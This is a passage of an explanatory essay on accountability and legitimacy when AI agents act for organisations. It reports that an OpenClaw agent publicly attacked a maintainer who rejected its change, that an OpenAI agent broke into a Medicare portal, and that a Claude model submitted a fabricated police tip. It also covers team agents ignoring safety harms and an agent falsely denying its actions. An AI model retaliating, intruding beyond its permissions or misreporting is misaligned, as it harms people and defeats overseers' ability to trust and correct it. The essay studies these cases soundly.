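| Accountability displacement | Does the person formally responsible have the authority to intervene? | 3 of 4 |
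| Ideological rationalisation | Do people avoid the excuse that the system is too complex to govern? | 0 of 1 |
| Economic-driven prioritisation | Does accountability survive pressure to cut costs? | 0 of 1 |

Two of the 20 conditions came only from the interviews. Some practitioners said that nobody can punish an AI system, and some had no contact with the accountability standards for their own work. The second matters to regulators because another standard won't help people who haven't heard of the existing ones.

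Nguyen and colleagues also found eight ways one category makes another worse. For example, longer supply chains make outcomes harder to trace, and people who can't trace how a system behaves struggle to supervise it in real time.

### An agent without a visible operator

In the OpenClaw case, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him, too quickly for any human to intervene.

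The agent had a blog and accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub and the social network X, all under an identity that passed for human. No operator had to invent this disguise, because OpenClaw's default template includes the line "You're becoming someone". For over a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mainly in discussions that linked to its blog instead of his own description of events. The agent posted an apology, then kept submitting changes to other projects.

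The open-source community became the forum because there was no operator to question. It could argue about the attack but could not obtain the agent's instructions or make anyone switch the agent off.

The count of 17 out of 20 overstates the problem. At least three of the conditions apply to any current AI system, including the tenant's scoring tool, because no such system is a legal person, is a natural person, or can experience consequences. These conditions matter only if someone wants to hold the software itself to account. One interviewee compared this to a dog bite, after which the victim sues the owner, not the dog. Some of the other answers describe the whole OpenClaw project, which has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, but the contributors didn't run the agent that attacked Shambaugh.

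Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they used three public sources and a single case, which they chose partly because OpenClaw is so autonomous. The count is therefore weak evidence about agents in a bank or a benefits office, where an employer knows who switched the system on.

### Would a registered operator solve the problem?

Nguyen and colleagues claim only that no effort can achieve accountability under the current arrangement. They compare the role of answering for a system to that of a company director. Expertise doesn't make anyone a director, because only an institution's rules can create the position and put someone in it. But institutions can change their rules. If GitHub had required every agent to have a registered operator with a verified identity, Shambaugh could have asked the operator that day what she had told the agent to do and whether she would stop it.

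The researchers largely accept this reply, and they rank the conditions by how hard they are to fix. Existing measures can fix some, such as confusion within a company about who is in charge. Most would require new rules, liabilities or incentives. These are possible, but people who benefit from the present arrangement will resist them. Accountability is out of reach under any rules only when the sole candidate for blame is an AI system that cannot experience punishment. For those cases, the researchers suggest making humans liable regardless of fault, or restricting where people may use such systems.

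So a city can always refuse to deal with an agent until a person or organisation takes responsibility for it. The study is more persuasive as a warning that nobody will take responsibility automatically, and that open-source software with a licence disclaiming all liability makes it easy for everyone to avoid it.

Registration has limits too. Anyone can run open-source software at home without registering it, so the requirement works only where a website, model company or payment firm can turn unregistered agents away. A registered operator may also know little about why her agent acted as it did. If she told it to "help with open-source projects" and went to bed, she could explain that instruction and why she gave it a blog, but not why it attacked Shambaugh. And a company could register a junior employee as the operator, even if that employee has no power to stop the agent.

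### Two known owners and two late accounts

In two incidents in 2026, it was always clear who had run the agent, and the company had kept records of what the agent did. The people affected still waited almost three months to hear about the incidents.

The first began when OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent found a way to make the server run commands without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that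 the agent had seen patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. The company told the government on 10 September, by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. It said it had spent the intervening time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The agency that runs the reporting portal noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

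The other incident involved Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which was making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone nearby who matched the description, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the dates when Anthropic found the tip and told the police.

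| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| The company found out | By 12 August | 28 September |
| The company told the agency | 10 September | 7 October |
| Days before the company found out | Up to 54 | 72 |
| Further days before it told the agency | At least 29 | 9 |

Most of the delay in both cases came before the company knew about the problem. The records existed, but nobody had read the relevant part. The owner-and-record rule assumes that someone will ask a question, but neither agency knew there was anything to ask about. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the Philadelphia police had the tip in their files but found it only after Anthropic contacted them. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that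 the Australian inquiry is also examining why the government's systems missed the breach.

The records were useful once somebody looked at them. Anthropic said its transcript suggested that Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive the police, though further analysis might change that view. The transcript also pointed to a human omission. Anthropic had forbidden the agent to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out filling in forms. An owner can answer for that omission without knowing why the model invented a witness. She can't rely only on the agent's account of what it did, because an agent has falsely denied its own action.

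An 83-day delay would be far more serious in a benefits office. If the tenant's agent wrongly closed four claims a day, it would close 332 in that time, and some of those claimants might already have lost their homes.

### How responsibility fades in a team of agents

The city's agent also relied on sub-agents, and dividing work among agents can change how carefully they behave. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model. They used five Claude models from Anthropic, usually running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

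In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much to prioritize saving lives over saving money.

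In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager divided it among eight coders who could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs detected a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means they missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 cases in the test. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about one for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1.

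Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Each coder's behaviour was defensible, because an agent that rewrites other people's work without permission can also cause harm.

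The researchers checked this explanation with a regression, a statistical comparison that holds chosen factors constant. Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. After they accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. These three behaviours therefore account for

(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

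of the gap. This isn't proof of cause, because a run that began with a more cautious plan might have produced both more testing and a safer program. The researchers also relied on another Claude model to label what the agents had done.

The average team score rose by about 26 points when the project manager named one of the eight coders safety lead, with responsibility for the safety of the whole program and authority to change any file. It rose by about 15 when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and by about 32 when the manager did both. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did having the coders review each other's work.

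The results were less consistent in other tasks. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, the gap between the single agent and the team was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. Combining the safety lead and the document brought four of the five models close to the single agent's score, but diffusion of responsibility consistently explained the gap only for Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical consulting proposals as a team than alone, and adding an independent ethics lead reversed this. The study tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

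An owner who has tested one agent can't assume that a team of copies will be as careful. The head of the benefits office would have to decide which agent checks the final outcome of a claim, and she, not that agent, would answer for the choice.

### Agent identity and delegated authority

Organisations that deal with an agent also need to know whom it represents and what it may do. The most detailed British proposals concern finance. Mills found that the UK has no definition of an agent's identity and no register of the people or firms that operate agents. If an agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank can't reliably tell the agent from an impostor or find out who will answer for it.

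One proposal would link a person's verified identity to a separate registered identity for the agent. The person would then grant the agent limited authority, which she could withdraw. Current consent rules are designed for a person who clicks "approve" at the moment of the action, which doesn't suit an agent that acts days or weeks later.

Suppose a saver lets her agent move up to £5,000 into a better account before the end of March. Her agent passes the job to a comparison firm's agent, which passes the transfer to a third. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the sets of actions that each agent may take, the chain is sound only if

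A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁

No agent can pass on more authority than it received. A bank that could check the whole chain would refuse a transfer of £6,000, or any transfer after the saver had withdrawn her permission. If something went wrong, it could also see at which handover an agent had exceeded its authority. Addleshaw Goddard, summarising Mills's proposals, would therefore have the usual log also record the agent's identity and the authority in force at the time.

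An action may not be sensible even if the chain is valid. The agent might move £4,000 into an account that locks the money away for two years, when the saver needs it for a house deposit in June. To judge whether the move was sensible, a forum would need a record of her goal as well as her limits. Mills therefore includes the goal, what the agent could observe and what happened afterwards in the data such systems require.

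The 2026 incidents show other limits. An agent that breaks into a server doesn't identify itself. The Philadelphia site could have required identification, but that would deter human witnesses who want to stay anonymous. Narrower permissions for the agent would have been more useful there. Anthropic listed forbidden actions but left out form submissions. A list of permitted actions, such as reading pages, would have excluded them by default.

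The market is already setting its own standards. Mills describes two groups of standards that don't work together, one for payments and the other for identity within businesses. A saver might be able to withdraw her permission easily on one platform but not on another. Firms also need to know who bears a loss. If they can't tell, they will probably ask the customer to confirm every step, which removes most of the reason for having an agent.

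The FCA announced in October 2026 that it would work with industry, other regulators and leading AI companies on a framework for agentic finance, covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (The Paypers, 2026). It has also published guidance for firms whose customers use AI agents to deal with them. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that these firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what its user has consented to and how that user can get help if something goes wrong.

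### Reporting failures and near-misses

If an agent mishandles the tenant's claim, someone has to notify her, because she could not learn this from the agent's identity or authority. In October, after Anthropic's report, Trump administration officials said that AI companies must now notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Legal 500 reports that the FCA has confirmed its existing rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses.

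A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would leave most of the delay in place. With a three-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 15 August, 57 days after it happened instead of 83. Anthropic would have had to report the false tip by 1 October, after 75 days instead of 81. To shorten the delay further, companies would have to monitor agents while they work, at least those that can change something outside the company.

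Near-misses can show where to look for problems. According to Information Age, the OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency before turning to the Medicare portal. The deputy prime minister had earlier described the agent's contact with other agencies as normal, so it is unclear how suspicious the attempt would have looked. But an alarm that paused the agent after repeated refusals might have prevented the breach, and a report of the failed attempt could have warned other agencies.

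The report also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's email sat unread in a public inbox. A government agency at least has security staff who eventually check such inboxes, but a tenant doesn't. If an agent wrongly closes her claim, the city should write to her directly, explain what the agent did, and reopen the claim without waiting for her to appeal.

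## Is power exercised through an opaque system legitimate if someone answers for it?

A city that promptly writes to the tenant, explains what its system did and reopens her claim has answered for a mistake, but it may still have had no right to let that system decide her claim. Whether a decision was correct, whether a forum can hold someone to account for it and whether the power behind it was legitimate are separate questions, as a few changes to the facts of the original refusal show.

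Suppose a manager installs the scoring tool without telling the council. The tool flags a tenant whose claim is false, the office refuses the claim, and nobody replies when she asks why. The refusal is correct, but nobody answers for it, and nobody gave the manager the power to use the tool.

Suppose the claim is honest and the tenant appeals. The manager brings complete records to the tribunal, answers every question and loses her job. She has been held to account, but the refusal was still wrong, and she can't gain authority the council never granted her by being candid afterwards.

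Or suppose the council approves the tool after a public debate, the city publishes its rules, and claimants can appeal. A careful caseworker misreads a document and refuses an honest claim. She then dies, and a flood destroys the file. The city had the power to decide the claim and used it properly, but the refusal was wrong and nobody can now explain it.

The owner-and-record rule is mainly a way to secure accountability. Its defenders need a further argument to show that a city may decide people's claims using a model nobody understands.

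### Lazar's argument from publicity

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, sets out what that argument would have to show. He defines power as one-way control: the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. His reasoning has four steps:

1. People use computational systems to gain new power over others and to intensify the power they already have.
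2. Unless something of overwhelming moral importance is at stake, such power is permissible only if people exercise it in the right way and have the right to exercise it.
3. Power meets those standards only if members of the political community can find out that it does.
4. They can find this out only if the powerful can explain their decisions, including how they use the systems.

COMPAS, which scores people under arrest, illustrates the first step. Before such tools existed, people could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness over another. The vendor in the tenant's case has similar power if it sells its tool to forty cities, because one edit to the model's instructions changes how all of them treat a claimant whose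 sister has moved out.

Lazar thinks power is exercised "the right way" when the powerful stay within set limits, apply rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike and face real challenge when they fail. Accountability is therefore one part of legitimacy on his view. The powerful also need the right to exercise power, which he thinks comes from authorisation by the people subject to it, usually through democratic processes, and not from competence alone.

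Lazar supports the third step, which he calls the publicity requirement, with a story about litter. A town decides to appoint 1,000 special constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up a wrapper you didn't drop. She really is a constable, but neither you nor any bystander can check, so it's doubtful that her order gives anyone a reason to act. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed.

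Lazar also argues that if you can't tell whether an official is treating you as an equal, you don't have an equal relationship with her. This argument is easier to dispute, because an office that worked in secret might treat everyone as equals without being able to prove it. Lazar would reply that social relations consist partly in how people understand them. A critic who rejects that reply must still answer his more practical point that people can't sensibly renew or withdraw an authorisation if they don't know how officials are using it.

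The constable could solve her problem by carrying a dated letter of appointment. The equivalent for the tenant is a record linking the decision to refuse her back through the contract to the council's vote.

### Explaining the policy or explaining one refusal

Lazar doesn't conclude that the fourth step rules out a language model whose scores nobody can explain, although it seems to. He thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community and only partly to the person affected. They don't have to explain every decision as they make it, as long as they could if somebody asked. Depending on the stakes and on what is feasible, they can show either that a single decision was proper or that the system behind it is. The test is whether a reasonably competent citizen could tell that the power is legitimate.

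Citizens would still need an explanation of the system that covers which rules the city meant to apply, whether the software changed them, what data went into the model, who made which choices, and how easily the results could have been different. Suppose the vendor built two versions of the tool, each of which wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 honest claims. If the two versions agree on just 100 of those claims, 98 tenants are under suspicion only because the vendor shipped the first version. The vendor can discover this by running both versions, and the city can publish it, although neither can explain any individual score.

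The tenant's tool would probably fail on the first item. Lazar requires significant decisions to follow clear, defensible rules, and nobody can state the rule the model uses to assess a claim. Using the score only to choose which files to check first would avoid this problem.

On this view, even a well-tested opaque model has a drawback. Lazar compares a community that relies on one to a man who bases every decision on his horoscope and, by luck, does well. He is less in charge of his life than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. Lazar treats being in charge as a matter of degree, so this drawback is a reason against using the model but doesn't settle whether the city may use it.

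Some explanations would help people cheat. If the city published every detail that raises a score, false claimants would leave those details out of their claims. Lazar suggests that officials can explain such systems to the public's representatives in a secure setting, as he thinks armed forces should when they use AI against an adversary. Councillors could see the fraud signals in a closed session. This would keep the signals from false claimants, but the tenant still wouldn't get an explanation she could use.

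The argument applies less directly to companies. Lazar distinguishes three kinds of power that people authorise others to use: in their name, on their behalf, or merely by their leave. A city acts in its residents' name. A platform that removes pirated films under legal pressure enforces rules on the public's behalf, and Lazar holds it to much the same standards as a city. An ordinary lender acts only by the public's leave, so the procedural standards may not bind it. He doubts that users' acceptance of a company's terms and conditions can make up for this, because consent means little when people have no reasonable alternative.

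### The interest in planning and contesting

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh begins with the person affected. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), she asks what makes Kafka's *The Trial* so horrifying. Officials arrest Josef K., never tell him the charge and eventually execute him. He can't adjust his behaviour to the rules because he doesn't know them, and he can't contest a mistake because he doesn't know what the officials think he did. He also has no say in the rules.

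Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things informed self-advocacy. She argues that people have a right to explanations because the interest in self-advocacy is important and under threat, explanations protect it better than the alternatives, and organisations can provide them without too great a burden. People have this right against hierarchical institutions they can't realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods. It could therefore bind an employer or lender that Lazar's argument might exempt.

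Planning and contesting call for different information. To plan, the tenant needs to know before she applies what claimants generally have to do to succeed, such as giving an exact rent figure. To contest the refusal, she needs to know the rule the city applied and why it thinks the rule was appropriate. Vredenburgh doesn't usually require an explanation of the motives behind a single decision. Anyone who learned that Robodebt spread annual income evenly over the year could see why it went wrong for seasonal workers, without knowing the officials' motives.

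Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people need only evidence that something is wrong, which an audit could supply more cheaply. Behm, an American, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. If an employer had been required to explain why the test was relevant to stacking shelves, they would have had something to dispute.

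The cost condition is harder to meet because a simple explanation may leave out what mattered, and a detailed one may be useless to anyone who can't afford an expert. Vredenburgh proposes that organisations describe their rules at a high level and that experts help people use these descriptions for free. For complex models, she relies on what she considers inexpensive techniques for building a simpler model that imitates the opaque one.

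That was optimistic for a language model reading free text. Suppose the vendor's simple summary of the tool fits nine in ten flagged claims. About 28 of the 278 flagged claimants would then receive an explanation that doesn't fit their case, and the summary wouldn't show which ones. A claimant who planned her next application around that explanation might be refused again. Vredenburgh's argument may therefore support a stronger conclusion than she draws: if an institution can't give an accurate enough account of its rules, it should use a system whose rules it can state.

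*No right to an explanation*, however, argues that people have no right to most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions.

### The case for justification instead

Opponents of explanation requirements still think the city should be able to justify using the tool, by its results, proper testing and a fair procedure. Babic and colleagues develop this position by distinguishing motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, a man who fears he has a blood-borne disease gives blood because the donation service will test it. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

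Courts mostly care about normative reasons, the ones that would justify a decision. An American appeals court reviews the reasons a trial judge wrote down and doesn't try to find out what actually moved her. Babic and colleagues want the same for AI. Methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to reveal what produced a model's output, which a justification isn't meant to do, and in their view these methods fail.

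They compare an opaque model that predicts when a patient will die with one that decides who gets a donated organ. The first resembles a system that Stanford researchers built to identify people who might need palliative care. Explaining how the models reached their results wouldn't settle whether a doctor should tell the patient the prediction, which depends on the patient's dignity and autonomy, or whether the ranking of organ candidates was fair.

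The cases also differ in what testing can establish. Doctors can compare a predicted death with what happens to the patient. No later event reveals who should have received a kidney, because that depends on how much weight society gives to need, age, waiting time and the chance of success. A benefits tool raises both kinds of question. Investigators can check whether a claim is false, but how many honest tenants the city may wrongly suspect to catch one cheat is a moral choice that cannot be settled by measuring the tool's accuracy.

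Babic and colleagues test their idea on an invented queue of 100 kidney patients. The 50 Black patients are young and in good health, the 50 White patients are older and in poor health, and the algorithm puts all the White patients first. Tom, one of the Black patients, is in position 57, and it's hard to see what could justify his place. The hospital might say that it drew lots, so that everyone had the same chance. A justification that rests on procedure needs evidence that the procedure took place, and Tom would have every reason to demand the record of the draw, because a fair one would put all 50 White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

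This view still rules out some decisions. The tenant could reasonably demand a normative reason for refusing her, such as proof that her sister still lived with her. The caseworker found none, so the refusal is unjustified even though nobody asked how the model works. The city might still try to justify the overall practice by citing the tool's accuracy. Babic and colleagues don't decide whether a justification should rest on the process, the outcomes or both, and they expect the answer to vary by field. But they think people have an especially strong claim to a justification when a decision distributes scarce resources.

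Lazar objects that a justification shows only that power served a good end. A wise and benign dictator could justify every decree, and his subjects would still have good reason to remove him. Lazar accepts that doctors may prefer an unexplained treatment that works better, but he attributes this to three features of medicine. Researchers can verify the treatment in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. The benefits office can arrange some verification, but its interests conflict with the tenant's because the city saves money whenever it refuses a claim, even an honest one.

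The two sides would accept much of the same evidence, such as test results, error rates for different groups and a record of the procedure. They disagree about whether good evidence is enough when the people subject to the system never agreed to it. The objection that it is not enough is strong for a city, because councillors can easily put the tool to a vote. The objection is weaker in an emergency, when waiting for authorisation might lead to deaths, and Lazar allows for that.

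### Pamuk's objection to dependence on experts

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2025) argues that common forms of explanation can worsen the imbalance of power. She first criticizes counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed the result. The letter the head of the benefits office drafted for the tenant contains two of these.

Such an explanation gives the tenant the power to correct her rent figure, but it also gives the city power over her. She has to take the advice on trust, and the city or its vendor chose which of many possible changes to mention. The stakes are higher in child protection, where parents might hear that they could keep their child if they moved house or began mental health treatment. Few would dare to refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them. Each person who complies also makes the model look more accurate,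 which makes it harder to reform. The advice also implies that the claimant is at fault rather than the tool.

Even with full disclosure, ordinary people can't interpret a model's parameters or the output of an explanation method like SHAP, so they depend on specialists to select and translate the information. Officials often depend on the same specialists, some of whom work for the companies that built the system. Pamuk's example is a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores the risk that a child will suffer maltreatment. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Some researchers found that the tool reduced racial bias, while others found racial disparities in its predictions, which staff had limited by distrusting its advice. The families most affected had no public forum in which officials defended the choices behind the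 tool.

One response would be to give the public better tools for checking these decisions. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026) that AI powerful enough to make important decisions is powerful enough to scrutinise them, and that governments should widen access to it. A tenants' association could use a language model to look for patterns in a thousand refusals. The association would then depend on a second system it couldn't fully check, although it could at least choose that system itself.

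Pamuk proposes that officials justify the system as a whole, in public and in terms people can follow. They would explain what goal they set for it, how well its makers trained it to meet that goal, and who gained and lost from its use. The public would then judge the answers by standards it had worked out politically, through hearings, legislatures, the press and protest.

She points to the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in 2020, after the government cancelled the exams. British universities use these grades for admission. The algorithm drew on each school's past results, and nearly 40% of students received lower grades than they expected. Good students at large state schools had their grades reduced the most. Telling individual students how they could have earned better grades would have hidden this pattern. Once officials explained that they had designed the system to prevent grade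 inflation, people could see whom that choice had hurt. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts.

Pamuk uses the case against Lazar as well. The education secretary had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules, and it didn't discriminate on any legally protected ground, so she thinks it would pass his test. That is debatable, since Lazar also wants like cases treated alike, and the algorithm could give two equally able students different grades because of the schools they attended. He wants the value judgements in a system's design to be on the public record too. Their main disagreement is over who sets the standard. In Lazar's account, citizens check whether officials met existing requirements, while in Pamuk's they can decide that the requirements were wrong.

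The A-level case suits her remedy better than the tenant's does. The algorithm wasn't a learning model, so officials could say exactly what it did. Hundreds of thousands of families received their results at the same time and knew whom to blame. Refused tenants get their letters one at a time and seldom meet, so a public hearing on the benefits tool might draw only a handful of people.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, warns that designers fix a system's priorities long before residents can see the pattern of harm those priorities cause. He imagines a city platform that automatically balances costs against environmental and performance targets. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, and police patrols go where earlier patrols recorded the most incidents. Nothing has malfunctioned, and no single decision is clearly wrong. Santoro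 therefore wants officials to authorise what a system may optimise before anyone switches it on. In the tenant's city, councillors would have to vote on a sentence such as "the tool may wrongly flag up to 200 honest claims a year", and some would be uncomfortable supporting it.

### Are there decisions that nobody may delegate?

All these views allow a community to hand some decisions to an opaque system if it does so properly. Perhaps certain decisions should stay with people however well the system performs.

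On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, according to the Catholic World News article *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. In his view, many of the right principles are already known, and the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

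Requiring human oversight is less strict than requiring a human to make the decision. It would let a model recommend detaining someone as long as a person supervised the process, and reviewers often follow a machine's advice when they shouldn't. How well oversight protects people therefore depends largely on the institutions the Pope calls for. It is also unclear whether his categories cover the tenant who was refused housing benefit. Losing housing benefit is not formally a matter of life or freedom, though it may become one for a family that ends up homeless.

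The following month, AI company leaders disagreed about much larger transfers of power. On 25 November, Madison Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person. Supporters compare the idea to self-driving cars. They make an extreme version of the argument from results, that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, it would be irrational or even wrong to keep control from it.

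Other leaders had already objected to such a transfer without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that if curing cancer meant losing all control over the future, that was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

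Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that he held no such view. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post in full. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose advocates have always promised faster and better decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, nobody should trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. His argument is close to Lazar's point about the benign dictator.

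Amodei distinguished governing from doing tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called his view on automating tasks mixed. It can save lives, but he saw grounds for limits where AI builds its own successors, where jobs disappear too quickly, where people can't trust an AI system's work on safety research, and where people would rather do something themselves. He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him about the slogans, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

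Madison Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei that seem harder to reconcile with firm human control. In February 2026 he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He may have different cases in mind from the Pope, whose position sounds like the opposite. Braking a car automatically and ending a hospital patient's treatment are both life-or-death decisions, but only the second involves choosing whose interests should prevail.

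Amodei's distinction is hard to apply because many public decisions fall on both sides of it. Processing a housing claim is a task, but it is also a small act of government, since the city is using public power to decide what someone may have. If the council defines who qualifies and the tool only checks documents against that definition, the people's representatives still govern. If the tool can set its own criteria for what makes a claimant suspect, it is in effect making policy that nobody voted for.

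This suggests reserving the choice of standards for people, in addition to any list of protected subjects. Babic and colleagues similarly argue that people shouldn't hand the choice between ethical principles to a machine, at least for now. Lazar's account implies another limit. If authorisation counts only while people can withdraw it, a community can't legitimately authorise a system it couldn't switch off. A city may unintentionally come close to that position if it dismisses its caseworkers and loses the skill to assess claims by hand.

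### What each view would add to the rule

| View | Condition it would add to an owner and a record | What this would mean for the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lazar | Authorisation that people can trace and withdraw, and an explanation of the system that a competent citizen can follow | A council vote that lapses unless renewed, with the vote and the contract in the record |
| Vredenburgh | Usable rules before the decision and reasons after it | Published guidance for claimants, and a free adviser for those whom the city refuses |
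| Babic and colleagues | A moral justification for who benefits and who bears the errors | A reason for each refusal that the owner would defend with the score left out |
| Pamuk | Public scrutiny of goals and effects, by standards the public sets | A yearly hearing on errors by group, before a body that can change or end the tool |
| Pope Leo XIV | Human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and force | Real supervision of any refusal likely to cost someone her home, if his categories extend that far |
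| Amodei | Democratic control of government, with limits on some automated tasks | Councillors, not the vendor or the model, decide what counts against a claimant |

Some of these conditions conflict. Guidance detailed enough to help honest tenants plan may also help dishonest ones work out what to leave out. The city could publish what claimants must supply and show the fraud signals only to councillors, but a tenant refused because of one of those signals would still need to know what it was.

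The head of the benefits office can't meet most of the conditions by herself. She can give reasons and keep records, but she can't authorise her own tool, decide how many tenants the city may wrongly suspect, or set up a body that can overrule her. Those jobs belong to the council, so its members also have to answer for the tool.
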